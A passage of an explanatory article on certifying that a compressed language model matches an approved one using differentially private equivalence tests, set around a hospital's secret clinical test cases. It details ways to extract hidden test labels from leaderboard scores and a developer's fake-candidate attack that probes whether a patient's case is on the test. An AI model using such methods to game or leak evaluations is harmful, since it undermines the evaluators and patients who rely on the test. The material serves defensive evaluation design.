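# Differentially private equivalence tests for AI models: certifying a match without revealing the test items

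## The problem and the two ideas it joins

A differentially private equivalence test is a statistical procedure for showing that two systems perform within a preset margin of each other, while limiting what the published result reveals about any single record in the data. It combines equivalence testing with differential privacy. Statisticians developed equivalence tests largely for drug trials, where the maker of a generic medicine has to show that the drug behaves like the original. Computer scientists developed differential privacy for releasing statistics about confidential databases. The Census Bureau and large technology companies already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

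For AI models, the records are test items, meaning questions, prompts or cases, each with a rule for scoring the answer. Biostatisticians have published private equivalence tests, and machine-learning researchers have published non-private ones for AI models. A literature search found no work that combines the two for AI models, so the numbers in the hospital example are original calculations.

### A hospital, a developer and 2,600 cases

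Suppose a hospital group holds 2,600 cases that its clinicians wrote from real patient records, each with an agreed answer. The group has approved a large language model for clinical advice, and the model's developer now offers a compressed version that costs less to run. The developer wants a certificate, meaning a published verdict that the compressed model (the candidate) scores within an equivalence margin, m, of three percentage points of the approved one (the reference).

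Hospitals have good reason to want the smaller model. Patient data generally cannot leave an institution's control, so clinical teams can often use only a system that runs on the hospital's own machines (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026, *From Small to Large*). In the same paper, the smaller model from each of six providers scored an average of 8.7 points lower than the larger one on 3,076 medical questions. These were separate models of different sizes, and a well-compressed copy may lose much less, but a hospital still has reason to check before buying.

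The hospital group, which holds the test items, wants to keep the cases and the answer key from the developer, and the developer wants to keep its model weights and the code that runs them from the hospital group. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dual confidentiality dilemma. The patients whose cases are used also have a stake but no say in the arrangement, as do the other hospitals that will rely on a certificate without seeing the cases or the weights.

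### Why item holders keep test items secret

The hospital's first reason is that the cases contain personal data. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 medical benchmarks and kept 14 private, citing privacy, regulation and the wish to keep the data out of model training.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a model is trained on patient text. The study tested a language model trained further on 378,000 clinical notes. When given only routine details of a visit, such as the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice, the model often reproduced notes word for word. Its outputs also separated patients with a sensitive diagnosis from those without, with an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. (AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random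 patient who has the diagnosis above a random one who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) Training on a few thousand test cases would expose much less patient text than training on 378,000 notes, but the harm would be of the same kind.

Other items are dangerous in themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute, for example, supplied Trask and colleagues with a private set of prompts for eliciting harmful content from a model in a Singaporean setting. Publishing such a set would give attackers prompts to try. It would also let a developer block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

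Contamination is another concern, even for harmless questions. A model is contaminated when test items, or close copies of them, have entered its training data, so that its score partly measures memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level up to about ten copies and rose sharply at around a hundred. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers.

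Their largest model had only 344 million parameters. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports inflated scores in a model with seven billion parameters. The model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when its fine-tuning data included three copies of each, compared with 42.5% when it was instead fine-tuned on a slightly larger amount of clean data.

It is less clear how much of a strong model's score comes from memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices of public medical questions and asked for the missing question. The strongest models rebuilt about one in four questions, but their accuracy held up on the ones they could not rebuild, which suggests that their scores did not depend mainly on memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that the probe is indirect, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive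 choices without having seen it.

Contamination weakens an equivalence certificate. If both models have memorized the 2,600 cases, both will score near the top, and their matching scores will be poor evidence of how they compare on new patients.

### Private content, public design

Outsiders cannot check a secret test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, and the method of adding up the scores. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

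The SAT, the American college admissions test, is a precedent for keeping test questions secret while publishing the test's design. The College Board guards its live questions but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST does nearly the same with its face recognition tests, sequestering the images and publishing reports. Scale AI, a data company, hides both the questions and many details of the design for its SEAL leaderboards. It also has a conflict of interest, because it supplies training data to model developers. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything and accepts the risk of contamination, though it withholds some medical items to protect patients.

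Truong and colleagues also draw on several economic models in which one party rewards another based on a measured score. In these models, hiding or randomizing part of the measure makes gaming less attractive. They acknowledge that opacity backfires in other models, for instance when the evaluator does not know what the evaluated party believes about the test. Defenders of full openness object on practical grounds that hidden parts favor whoever has inside access, and they argue that the remedy for contamination is a steady supply of new questions.

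Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds, but the hospital's certificate needs a public equivalence margin, because its whole claim is that the match is "within three points." The group must also fix the margin before anyone sees a score, or it could pick one wide enough to pass. Differential privacy suits a public design well because its guarantee holds even if everyone knows the algorithm and the noise distribution, as long as the random draw stays secret.

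There is also evidence that keeping test data private does little to prevent saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close together, near the best result so far, that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and placed 29 in their two highest saturation bands. Private benchmarks appeared no better than public ones, and the most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and number of items. They advise against relying on hidden test sets alone.

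That finding is tentative because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The count of 29 is also uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues computed their error bars from the square root of the number of items to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. When they used the actual number instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

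A benchmark can saturate without being contaminated, because models have legitimately mastered it, and secrecy would not and should not prevent that. The hospital has a duty to its patients whether or not the benchmark saturates.

### From "no difference found" to equivalence

Failing to find a difference is not evidence of sameness, and this general problem affects the comparison of public and private benchmarks. An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that two models are equally good, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis. A test with few cases rarely rejects it. Suppose the developer tries only 50 cases, and the approved model gets 45 right and the compressed one 41. They disagree on ten cases, with the approved model right on seven and the compressed model right on three. An exact test on those ten disagreements gives p = 0.34.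 The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" after a drop of eight percentage points, and trying fewer cases would make that result easier to obtain.

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the models differ by at least m. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the data to show both that the difference is above −m and that it is below +m. With each test at the 5% level, the models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. In the 50-case trial, the interval runs from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 2, so the compressed model fails the test.

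With all 2,600 cases and the models still disagreeing on one in five, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 points on either side of the observed difference. A compressed model that scores one point lower passes the three-point margin, but one that scores two points lower does not. A small or noisy test now hurts the developer, who is asking for the certificate.

An equivalence test still needs a good set of items, even though it reverses the hypothesis. Akhtar and colleagues' study includes a saturated benchmark of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Any two of these models would pass a three-point equivalence test on that benchmark, however much they differ on harder mathematics.

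### Three ways for an item to get out

The developer can use the equivalence test to check whether two models match, but the test doesn't keep the hospital's cases private. A case can leak through the model's input, the published results, or the developer's tuning.

Test items leak most easily through the model's input, because a model has to read an item to answer it. When a model is queried through an API (the usual way to query a commercial model over the internet), its developer receives every question in plain text. Truong and colleagues observe that people cannot memorize and pass on much of an exam they sit once. Each API call, however, gives the provider another chance to log the item, store it or train on it. According to a survey cited in *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models just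 by running evaluations on them.

Developers can promise not to keep logs, but Trask and colleagues note that even an honest promise can be broken by accident. The hospital could run the models itself if it had the weights, but developers rarely share them, and the test needs answers from both the approved model and the compressed one. Secure enclaves, hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator, are one way around this problem.

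Published results leak less, but every score is computed from the test items and so reveals some information about them. If the hospital reports the number of correct answers on all 2,600 cases, and reports it again after one patient withdraws, anyone can subtract one count from the other to learn whether the model got that patient's case right.

A developer can tune a model on feedback from a test without seeing the items, by submitting one variant after another and keeping whichever scores best. Truong and colleagues recount reports that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. Some of the winning variant's lead comes from luck and some from adaptation to that particular test.

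Differential privacy acts only on the published results, so adding noise to a verdict doesn't help if the developer has already read the case. It only partly prevents the developer from tuning a model to the test. It limits how much all the permitted feedback together can reveal about any one case, and it forces the hospital to ration that feedback. But by design, it allows the results to reveal facts about the collection as a whole. If most of the cases concern heart failure, repeated scores may reveal this, and the developer can then train for heart failure.

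### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of a randomized procedure, M, that takes a dataset and produces an output. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record: the hospital's 2,600 cases, and the same 2,600 with any one case replaced by any other. Such datasets are neighbours. The procedure is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

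Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the procedure's own random draws. Replacing one case with another changes the probability of any result the hospital might publish by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1.

If someone knows 2,599 of the cases and thinks two possibilities for the last one are equally likely, seeing the output can make them at most 52.5% sure of either possibility when ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure when ε = 1.

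Some texts count datasets as neighbours when one has an extra record, instead of a replaced one, but replacement is the natural choice when the number of cases is public and fixed. The guarantee covers one record, which here means one case. If five cases come from the same patient, the bound for that patient is e^(5ε), which is far weaker. Loose privacy claims are common enough that NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organizations judge them. The claims it covers include a software vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data.

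Dwork, McSherry and colleagues meet the definition by computing the true answer and adding random noise to it (*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*). The amount of noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most the result can change when one record changes. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked at zero, with scale b = Δ/ε. The variance is 2b² (lecture notes, *Introduction to Differential Privacy*), so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.41 × b.

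Suppose the compressed model answers 2,210 of the 2,600 cases correctly, or 85.0%. Replacing one case can change the count by at most one, so the sensitivity of the accuracy is 1/2,600, or 0.038 percentage points. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.054 points, and the hospital might publish 85.03% or 84.96%. The sampling error of a score on 2,600 cases is about 0.70 points, roughly thirteen times the noise, so the noise adds almost nothing to the total error. With ε = 0.1, the noise grows to 0.54 points, which is comparable to the sampling error. On a test of only 50 cases, the noise would be 2.8 points even at ε = 1.

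The difference between two models' scores is twice as sensitive as a single score, because a case that only the approved model gets right can be replaced by one that only the compressed model gets right. At ε = 1, the noise added to the difference has a standard deviation of 0.11 points, which is still small compared with a three-point margin.

Privacy loss adds up over repeated releases. A release at ε = 0.3 and another at ε = 0.7, both from the same cases, together guarantee only ε = 1. The hospital therefore fixes a total, called the privacy budget, and stops publishing when it is used up. One certificate fits comfortably within a total of ε = 1. If twenty certificates share that total equally, each gets ε = 0.05, and the noise on each difference has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is most of the three-point margin.

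## How scores reveal test items, and what differential privacy limits

A test score can reveal individual test items, even though it is an average over many of them, because whoever submits the answers can choose them so that the score depends on the hidden items in a known way. Researchers have recovered whole answer keys this way, without looking at the questions.

### Recovering an answer key from scores

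In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) attacked a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 cervical images into three classes. They submitted a probability for each class, and Kaggle returned their log-loss, which is the average over all images of −ln(p), where p is the probability the contestant gave to the true class. The loss on an image is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one.

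Whitehill illustrates the attack with a test of two images, each in class A, B or C. For image 1 the contestant submits the probabilities e^−2, e^−1 and whatever remains. For image 2 the contestant submits e^−8, e^−4 and the remainder. If image 1 is an A and image 2 is a B, the loss is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Working out the other eight possible answer keys gives these losses:

| | Image 2 is A | Image 2 is B | Image 2 is C |
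|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Image 1 is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| Image 1 is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

No two entries are the same, so the reported loss gives away both labels.

On a longer test, the contestant solves a few images at a time. Images not yet reached get a probability of one third for every class, so their share of the loss is the same whatever their labels are. Images already solved get near-certainty on the right class and add almost nothing. The contestant subtracts these known amounts from the loss and tries every combination of labels for the current images until one matches the remainder. Whitehill could solve six images per query. With seven, some combinations gave losses too close together to tell apart.

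Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in 98 queries without training a model or downloading the images, and reached a perfect loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848. The final ranking used a larger test set, three quarters of which Kaggle had not scored before, and Whitehill dropped to 225th.

Rounding the scores makes the attack less accurate. Whitehill simulated a website that scores only a fixed, secret quarter of 2,048 items. The attack inferred 93.6% of the labels correctly when the website reported log-loss to five decimal places, 47.8% with two, and 38.8% with one. Guessing would get 33.3%. Whitehill's earlier paper, *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015), showed that AUROC scores can also reveal some labels.

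In principle, one query is enough to recover every label in a test of any length. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) assigns a different prime number to each item. For example, five items with labels 0 or 1 could have the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. For the item with prime q, the attacker submits a probability of q/(q + 1) that the label is 1. From the reported loss, the attacker can then calculate the product of the primes whose items have label 1. Because a whole number has only one factorization into primes, this product identifies those items. If it is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth items have label 1 and the others have label 0.

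But the loss has to be extremely precise. With ordinary computer arithmetic, the single query recovered every label only on tests of up to ten items. When Aggarwal and colleagues used one query for every five items, though, they recovered all 25,000 labels of a set of film reviews, and the computation took about 53 milliseconds.

They also found that adding noise to the score doesn't necessarily help. An attacker who knows a limit on the noise can choose probabilities so that the labels move the loss by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on times some unit larger than the noise. Each combination of labels then produces a loss far enough from the others to be identified despite the noise. With noise about as large as the loss, one query still recovered six labels, and repeated queries recovered all of them.

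This works because log-loss doesn't limit how much one item can change the score. As the probability on the true class approaches zero, −ln(p) grows without bound, so the sensitivity is infinite and no fixed amount of noise satisfies differential privacy. Contest websites often forbid probabilities below a floor such as 10^−15, which caps one item's loss at about 34.5. The cap is 1 when each item is scored right or wrong, so log-loss would still need about 34.5 times as much noise as accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest a different defense, randomized response, in which the test's owner randomly changes some of the labels before computing the score.

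### Too many answers that are too accurate

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003), published three years before differential privacy was defined, models a database as a string of n zeros and ones. An attacker picks groups of positions and asks how many ones each group contains, and the owner answers with some error. The paper proves that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct almost the entire string. The attacker looks for any string that fits all the answers. A string that differs from the true one in many places would almost certainly give the wrong count for at least one group, so any string that fits must be nearly right.

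The US Census Bureau later tried to reconstruct individual records from its published 2010 census tables. It produced a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted, although many of the records contained errors.

For the hospital, the string could record which of the 2,600 cases the approved model gets right. The square root of 2,600 is about 51 cases, or two percentage points. The theorem describes how the error must grow with n, so 51 is a rough scale, not a cutoff. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise on a count of correct answers has a standard deviation of 1.4 cases. Noise that small would not protect the cases against thousands of well-chosen questions. It protects them because the privacy budget stops the hospital from answering that many.

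### Scores from language-model leaderboards

Whitehill's contest had a fixed list of images and accepted raw probabilities. Language-model leaderboards usually run a model on the questions and publish its accuracy, which gives an attacker less information, but they publish many scores.

Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and returned about 10,000 scores. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organizers' report, each score could reveal "a tiny but non-zero amount of information" about the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that teams can infer features of the tasks by watching how the score moves when they change a submission. The number of scores doesn't show that any team did this. Still, the organizers changed the design, and the newer version has one hidden set of 120 tasks for scores during the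 competition and another 120 for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)). Kaggle splits its test sets in a similar way (*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026)).

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. An attacker submits thousands of random routers, which are programs that send each question to one of two language models. The attacker sees limited feedback on the routers and combines them by majority vote into a final router. This router exploits whichever choices happened to work on those particular questions, without improving either model.

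Allouah and Duchi ran the attack on four benchmarks, with 2,048 submissions on one and 32,768 on each of the others. They counted how often the final router ranked first on the attacked questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, this happened in 49% of trials on average, though in under 1% on one benchmark, HELM Lite. When it also revealed the separate task results of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average was 95%. Few honest developers would submit that many random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this problem.

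### One suspected case

A score can confirm a guess, which may be enough to harm a patient, but none of these attacks recovers the text of an unknown question.

Suppose someone at the developer suspects that a particular patient's case is on the hospital's test, and knows enough about the case to recognize it. The developer builds a fake candidate that passes every prompt to the approved model and returns its answer, unless the prompt matches the patient's age and rare diagnosis, in which case it returns nonsense. Assume the approved model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

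If the hospital publishes exact scores, they show 2,210 correct answers for the approved model and either 2,210 or 2,209 for the candidate. A drop of 1/2,600 proves that the case is on the test. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the approved model may have got the case wrong anyway. That model gets 85% of cases right, so a developer who started at even odds would now put the chance that the case is on the test at about 13%. Sampling error doesn't protect the test items, because both models answer the same 2,600 cases and the developer wants to know about those cases, not about patients in general.

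If the hospital published only a pass or a fail, that would usually hide whether any one case is on the test. It would not when the result is close to the threshold, and the developer can make it close. Suppose a candidate copies the approved model except for deliberate errors on some test cases the approved model gets right. With 64 such errors, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends down to −2.96 points, and the candidate passes the three-point margin. With 65, the interval extends to −3.004 and the candidate fails. So the developer builds a candidate with exactly 64 of these errors and adds an error on the suspected case. If the approved model would have got that case right, a fail means it is on the test.

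The developer could reach 64 without seeing the test by making the errors depend on an arbitrary feature of the prompt's text, then submitting versions with more or fewer errors until the verdict flips. By halving the range each time, the developer would need perhaps fifteen verdicts. The hospital could block this search by issuing only one verdict, but that would not stop a developer who already had 64 suitable cases from an earlier leak.

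A compressed model that wasn't built to cheat is very unlikely to score so close to the threshold that one test case decides the verdict. If it disagrees with the approved model on one case in five, the difference in correct answers varies by about 23 cases from sample to sample. Even if the model's true loss is exactly at the threshold, the chance that one case decides the verdict is under 2%. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every candidate, including one built to cheat, so it isn't enough for the pass-or-fail certificate to be safe in the average case.

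Differential privacy makes the verdict near the threshold partly random. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the fake candidate would pass half the time if the suspected case were not on the test. If the case is on the test, the candidate must pass between 45% and 55% of the time. The developer therefore learns very little from a single verdict about whether the case is on the test.

### How far a belief can move

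Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on what the developer can learn. The odds after seeing the result are at most e^ε times the odds before. From even odds, the highest possible belief is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which reaches 99.3% at ε = 5. Someone who starts with only a faint suspicion has further to go:

| ε | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
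| 0.5 | 1.6% | 15.5% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.995% |

These upper bounds have matching lower bounds. At ε = 0.1, a suspicion that starts at 50% cannot fall below 47.5%, so the result can't dispel it either.

### What counts as one record

So far one record has meant one case. Near and colleagues show why that choice matters in the 2023 draft of their guidelines for NIST, using the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the stand protects each sale, an observer can't tell whether the customer bought one latte more or fewer, but may well be able to tell that the customer bought hundreds. Near and colleagues argue that the unit of protection is in many ways more important than ε, and they recommend protecting everything one person contributes by default.

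Suppose one patient's long illness supplied 20 of the hospital's cases. If the hospital guarantees ε = 0.5 per case, the guarantee for that patient weakens to ε = 20 × 0.5 = 10. The table shows that at this level, a suspicion of 10% could become near-certainty. The developer can use the same kind of fake candidate as before, this time returning nonsense for all 20 cases, which moves the score by up to 20 cases.

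To give the patient ε = 0.5, the hospital has to scale the noise to all 20 cases. This raises the standard deviation of the noise on the difference between the two models from 0.22 points to 4.4 points. That is larger than the three-point margin, so no useful certificate is possible.

Near and colleagues describe a common remedy: cap how many records one person can contribute and drop the rest. How well it works depends on how evenly the cases are spread across patients. If 1,290 other patients supplied two cases each, a cap of two drops only 18 of the hospital's 2,600 cases and cuts the noise from 4.4 points to 0.44. But if 130 patients supplied 20 cases each, a cap of two leaves only 260 cases. The sampling error more than triples, and the noise stays at 4.4 points because each patient makes up 1/130 of the test whatever the cap.

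Items can also be related without coming from the same patient. An item holder might write 40 dangerous prompts from one template, changing only the name of the chemical. Anyone who learns that the template is on the test learns most of what was secret about all 40 prompts. With ε = 0.5 per prompt, the guarantee for the template is ε = 20, which is almost no protection. The item holder could average the scores within each template and treat the template as one record. The noise would then depend on the number of templates.

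The item holder must group related items before the test, because the mathematics doesn't determine which items belong together. Two cases about different patients may be near-copies because the same clinician wrote both, and a reworded question may contain the same secret as the original. Related items that the holder fails to group get only the weaker guarantee.

### What stays visible

Differential privacy allows the release of facts about the collection as a whole, and people can still use those facts to guess about individuals. Near and colleagues give the example of statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Leaving out one Joe would hardly change that finding, yet anyone could use it to make a good guess about him.

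The fake candidate can also reveal such facts. Suppose it returns nonsense for every question about heart failure, and the test has 500 of them, of which the approved model gets 425 right. The difference between the models is then 16 points, and noise of 0.11 points at ε = 1 is too small to hide it. As a rough guide, the noise on a published difference has a standard deviation of 2.8/ε cases, which can hide a group of about three cases at ε = 1 or about 28 at ε = 0.1, but not a topic that appears in hundreds of cases.

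A hospital would probably publish the topics of its test anyway. For a set of hazardous prompts, the topic may be the most sensitive part, for example if the prompts concentrate on one route to a weapon and the item holder doesn't want to draw attention to it. Publishing only a pass or a fail reveals less per test than publishing a noisy score, but the developer would still learn from a fail that the topic is well represented.

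The guarantee also doesn't cover anything else the item holder publishes. Near and colleagues point out that a differentially private release does not reduce the risk from an ordinary release based on the same data. If the hospital issues a private certificate and one of its clinicians publishes the exact scores in a journal article, the developer can get the scores from the article.

### Choosing epsilon

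In their draft guidelines, Near and colleagues describe a consensus that ε up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and Near and colleagues warn that the higher values do not always protect people in practice. In NIST's 2025 announcement of the final guidelines, one of its scientists said that "there is no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

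*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists some of the values of ε in use. Google used 2.64 for its daily reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Census Bureau used 17.14 for the 2020 census file on persons. Some researchers use 0.1, and others accept anything below 10. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, points out that at ε = 7 a suspicion can rise from 10% to above 99%, and asks whether guarantees like that mean anything.

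Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, argue that the usual ways of converting ε into a risk are too pessimistic. Because a single number can't fully describe how a procedure behaves, their method uses the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections. In an interview with SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, two of the researchers describe an example with Gaussian noise in which the maximum risk is 99% under the standard conversion and 26% under theirs. They add that even ε = 100 often limits practical attacks in empirical tests.

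That is a good reason not to dismiss the census figure. It helps the hospital much less, because the simple bound is already close to the actual risk for a single count with Laplace noise. Suppose the developer must choose between two equally likely counts that differ by one correct answer. At ε = 1, the best guess after seeing the noisy count is right 70% of the time, compared with the bound of 73%. At ε = 5, it is right 96% of the time.

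Published values of ε are also hard to compare, since 0.5 per case and 0.5 per patient can be very different guarantees. Researchers have built public registries of deployments that record such details, and slides by Howarth, a NIST scientist, list a planned launch of a NIST registry in about August 2026. *We Need a Standard* (2025) notes that existing registries do not always label the unit of protection clearly. The hospital would need to print that unit on the certificate next to ε.

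The hospital can choose ε based on the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose it decides that a developer with a 10% suspicion about a case should never get above 20%. The odds may then rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so ε can be at most ln(2.25), or 0.81. This adds 0.13 points of noise to the difference. The sampling error is 0.88 points if the models disagree on one case in five, so the hospital can choose a smaller ε without adding much error. At ε = 0.25 the noise is 0.44 points, which raises the total error by about 12%, and a 10% suspicion can rise only to 12.5%. If no patient has more than two cases, the same noise guarantees every patient ε = 0.5. Unlike the Census Bureau, which had to spread its privacy budget over a huge number of statistics, the hospital needs only one verdict, so it has little reason to set ε above 1 unless it plans to issue many certificates from the same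 cases.

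## Testing whether two models are equivalent

Adding noise can only weaken an equivalence test, so the hospital first needs a test that works without noise. That test has to allow for chance, for the way compression changes individual answers, and for a developer who picks the best of many candidates.

### The two one-sided tests

Write δ for the true difference in mean score, compressed model minus approved model, across all the cases the hospital might have drawn on. The 2,600 cases give an estimate of it, d̄, with a standard error SE. TOST sets up a null hypothesis for each way the models could fail to match:

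- δ ≤ −m: the compressed model is worse by at least the margin.
- δ ≥ +m: the compressed model is better by at least the margin.

Each hypothesis has its own statistic:

z₁ = (d̄ + m) / SE and z₂ = (d̄ − m) / SE.

The models pass if z₁ is above 1.645 and z₂ is below −1.645, the 5% cut-offs of the normal distribution. Small samples need slightly larger cut-offs. This test is equivalent to the earlier confidence-interval rule, because the 90% interval runs from d̄ − 1.645 × SE to d̄ + 1.645 × SE.

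Running two tests at 5% each still keeps the risk of a false pass to at most 5%. The true difference can't be both below −m and above +m, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and a false pass requires rejecting that one.

Schuirmann's *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) compared TOST with the power approach, which drug researchers used at the time. Researchers tested for a difference at the 5% level and also required an estimated 80% chance of detecting one if the drugs were not equivalent. Under that rule, a generic drug could fail because a very precise study detected a trivial difference.

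With TOST, a result can show a difference and equivalence at the same time. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes: equivalent, different, both, or neither. "Both" means the difference is real but small, and "neither" usually means there are too few data.

### Comparing the models case by case

Both models answer the same cases, so the hospital can score each case +1 if only the compressed model gets it right, −1 if only the approved model does, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is d̄. Their squares are 1 where exactly one model is right and 0 elsewhere, so the mean square is the discordance rate, p. The variance of a score is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

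variance = p − δ².

Even if the difference δ equals the full three-point margin, δ² is only 0.0009, which is negligible next to a discordance rate p of 0.2. The standard error is therefore close to √(p/n), where n is the number of cases.

Suppose the approved model gets 2,210 cases right and the compressed one gets 2,184, a loss of one percentage point. They disagree on 520 cases. The approved model is right on 273 of these and the compressed model on 247. The standard error is 0.88 points, which gives z₁ = 2.28 and z₂ = −4.56. The 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4, so the compressed model passes.

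Pairing helps most when the two models are very alike. Two unrelated models that each get 85% of cases right would disagree on about 25.5% of them, and the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be 0.99 points. Pairing gains the hospital little if the models disagree on one case in five, but if they disagree on one in twenty, the standard error falls to 0.44 points.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Twenty cases from one patient carry less information than twenty from different patients, so the hospital should average the scores within each patient before it computes the standard error. It can use the same grouping it chose for privacy.

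### How often compression changes an answer

The discordance rate determines how precise the test is, but developers rarely report it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) estimates it from public item-by-item results. The study covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models have 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters and were compressed by quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits.

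The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points, because most of the losses and gains cancelled out. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

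The factor of five is partly a result of small tests. Most of the comparisons cover a single subject of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects averaging about 246 questions each. With 246 questions and a discordance rate of 14%, chance alone would shift the score by more than 1.6 points half the time. On larger tests of equally similar models, the score would change less and the ratio would be larger.

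The rates also depend on who did the compression. The median rate was 13.7% in 1,398 comparisons of models that volunteers had compressed, mostly from 2023, and 4.8% in 309 comparisons of newer models from one vendor. The hospital's one in five is therefore pessimistic for a well-made copy. At 4.8%, the interval on 2,600 cases would be 0.7 points either side of the observed difference, so a compressed model could pass the test at the three-point margin with an observed loss of up to 2.3 points.

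Some disagreement would occur even without compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unchanged eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or software raised this rate to as much as 2.8%, although the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change an answer. The approved model would not perfectly match even itself, so the hospital can't reasonably demand a discordance rate of zero.

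A high discordance rate doesn't prove damage. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of the same model. One differed from the original on 8.7% of the items and scored 0.04 points higher. The other differed on 9.0% and scored 0.79 points lower.

Still, changed answers can matter to patients even when the average scores match. Suppose the compressed model gets 260 cases wrong that the approved model got right, and gets 260 cases right that the approved model got wrong. The scores are equal, but the new errors could all be on emergencies and the new correct answers all on routine coughs. An equivalence test on the mean can't rule this out. The hospital can give serious cases more weight in the score, or test the emergencies separately.

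### How many items the test needs

A planner usually wants a model that truly matches to have at least an 80% chance of passing. For this, Singh uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p / m².

At the median discordance rate of 12% and a margin of two percentage points, the sample-size calculation gives 1,855 items. But with that many items, a model that truly matches would pass only about 60% of the time.

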